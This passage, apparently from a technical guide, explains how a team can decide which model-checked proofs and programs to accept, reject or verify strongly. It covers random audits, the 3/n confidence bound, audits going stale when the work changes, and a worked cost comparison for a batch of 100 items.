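With targets of 1%, the algorithm used 46% fewer strong checks and solved only 1.1 percentage points fewer puzzles. The savings were smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where it reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while checking everything reached 63.5% with 2.8. DeepSeek-Chat's scores were less sharp on these problems, so more of them fell between the thresholds.

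The strong checks in both experiments relied on known answers, which someone checking a new proof doesn't have. Kiyani and colleagues also used different step sizes and starting thresholds for different tasks and targets, so a team with a new kind of work would have to find its own settings.

Meeting a target for the false-pass rate doesn't guarantee that most accepted work is sound, since that also depends on how much of the submitted work is flawed. The targets also apply only on average. An overall rate of 5% could be 1% for programs and 9% for proofs, because the algorithm uses only the score, not the kind of work. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A team can reduce the problem by keeping separate thresholds for proofs and programs.

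The stage of the work can also help determine which steps to check. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a preliminary test with a coding agent based on the model MiniMax-M2.7. Checking every step the agent took raised the total cost to 2.32 times the original, and the agent solved 76.0% of its tasks. Checking only the steps where it was finishing a task, about 4% of all steps, raised the cost to 1.29 times the original, and the agent solved 76.6%. Checks at regular intervals didn't bring the same benefit.

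### Auditing a random sample of passes

When a team accepts work without a strong check, it sees only the false passes that cause trouble. To estimate how common false passes are, it can give a strong check to a random sample of the passes. The sample has to be random, because picking the most interesting or suspicious passes will give a misleading rate.

If n audits find no faults, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate among passes is at most about 3/n. This is because, if a share e of passes is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in n audits is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. An acceptance threshold of 0.98 allows an error rate of up to 2%, so the team needs about 150 audits with no faults to support it. If one of the audits finds a fault, the team needs about 240 in total to support the same bound.

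This bound applies to the average pass. If the accepted items have scores from 0.98 to 1, those near 0.98 may be faulty more often than the rest, so a careful team would audit some of them separately. When an audit finds a fault, the team should recheck earlier passes that rely on the same argument or code.

The 3/n figure is an upper limit, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn against using it in further calculations as if it were the rate itself. Their example is Smith's newborn daughter, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the cautious figure of 3/13,000 as the test's false-positive rate gave only a 1.8% chance that the baby had the disorder, compared with 5.3% using their best estimate of the rate, which was based on the screening data and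 medical advice.

A team that only wants the lowest expected cost could therefore start accepting work before it has the 150 clean audits needed for 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%. If it initially considers every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, its estimate of the error rate after n clean audits is 1/(n + 2), which reaches 2% after 48 audits. Under another standard starting assumption, it takes only 24. Winkler and colleagues object that these supposedly neutral assumptions give different estimates when no errors have been found, and put far too much weight on high error rates. They recommend starting from what is already known, such as the checker's record on similar work.

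### When an audit goes out of date

An audit's results apply to the mix of work the team sampled from. Suppose 90% of submissions are sound, and the checker passes 10% of faulty submissions and rejects 10% of sound ones. Then 1.2% of the submissions it passes are faulty. If the team moves on to harder problems and only 60% of submissions are sound, that share rises to 6.9%, even though the checker's error rates haven't changed. If the new faults are also harder to spot and the checker passes 30% of faulty submissions, the share rises to 18%. The team can't detect either change from the clean audits of its earlier work.

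A stronger generator can cause the same problem, and in one case it raised a checker's false-pass rate from 32% to 83%. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to strong models' tendency to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

The checkers also raised more false alarms on harder problems, partly because they often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. A mistake in their own solution could lead them to reject a correct one. Zhou and colleagues found such mistakes in 39% of the false alarms on hard problems. A team that moves to harder work should therefore audit some rejections as well as passes.

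Han argues that a false-pass rate is specific to one pair of generator and checker, so a team should measure it on the generator's own mistakes, not on planted errors or another model's work. If the team changes the generator, the checker, the prompt or the kind of task, it should start a new audit count. It can still use old results to guide its expectations, but not to calculate the 3/n bound.

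### A batch of 100 proofs and programs

Suppose a team receives 60 proofs and 40 programs. For simplicity, every item has the mathematician's figures, so a false pass loses 50 hours, a false alarm loses 5 and a strong check takes 1. The team runs the programs against their tests, and a model reviews everything. The team then uses the record of similar work that experts have judged to convert the results into probabilities, and applies the thresholds of 0.20 and 0.98.

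| Work | Items | p | Model's verdict | Team's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass the tests and the review | 28 | 0.99 | pass | accept |
| Programs that pass the tests but not the review | 6 | 0.50 | reject | strong check |
| Programs that fail both | 6 | 0.05 | reject | reject |
| Proofs passed with a high score | 22 | 0.99 | pass | accept |
| Proofs passed with a lower score | 20 | 0.80 | pass | strong check |
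| Proofs rejected for a vague reason | 10 | 0.40 | reject | strong check |
| Proofs rejected for a specific error | 8 | 0.05 | reject | reject |

The team sends 36 items for a strong check because they fall between the thresholds. It also audits a random 5 of the 50 items it would accept and a random 2 of the 14 it would reject, which makes 43 strong checks. Errors among the other 45 acceptances are expected to take 45 × 0.01 × 50 = 22.5 hours, and errors among the other 12 rejections 12 × 0.05 × 5 = 3 hours. Adding the 43 hours of strong checks brings the expected total to 68.5 hours. The table leaves out the cost of running the model and the tests, which is small by comparison.

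| Policy | Strong checks | Expected false passes | Expected false alarms | Total cost (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every model pass and reject the rest | 0 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 263.5 |
| Accept if p is at least 0.91 and reject the rest | 0 | 0.5 | 23.7 | 143.5 |
| Give everything a strong check | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Use two thresholds and audits | 43 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 68.5 |

Most of the time saved, compared with accepting every model pass, comes from checking the 20 proofs with a p of 0.80. Accepting them would lead to an expected loss of 200 hours, and checking them takes 20. The seven audits add only 4 hours to the total, because each one also removes the risk of a mistake on that item.

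The hours lost to a mistake can differ between items. If one of the accepted programs handled payments and a false pass on it meant losing 5,000 hours, its threshold for acceptance would be 0.9998, so it would need a strong check despite its p of 0.99.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.99 for the share of accepted items that are sound. If the share were only 95%, the two-threshold policy would take 158.5 hours, far more than checking everything. The policy saves time only if at least 97.6% of the items it accepts are sound. Five audits are too few to detect a shortfall quickly, because they would find no fault 77% of the time even if the true share were 95%.

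At five audits per batch, the team would need 30 batches to collect 150. It could instead give all 50 high-scoring items a strong check in each of the first three batches, which would add about 67.5 hours in total. The team would lose the same amount of time in a single batch by accepting those items if only 95% were sound.

If all 150 audits were clean, the 2% bound would apply to the same mix of programs and proofs. The sample would include only 66 proofs, which on their own support a bound of about 4.5%. The team would need about 84 more clean audits of proofs before accepting a batch of only proofs at the 0.98 threshold.
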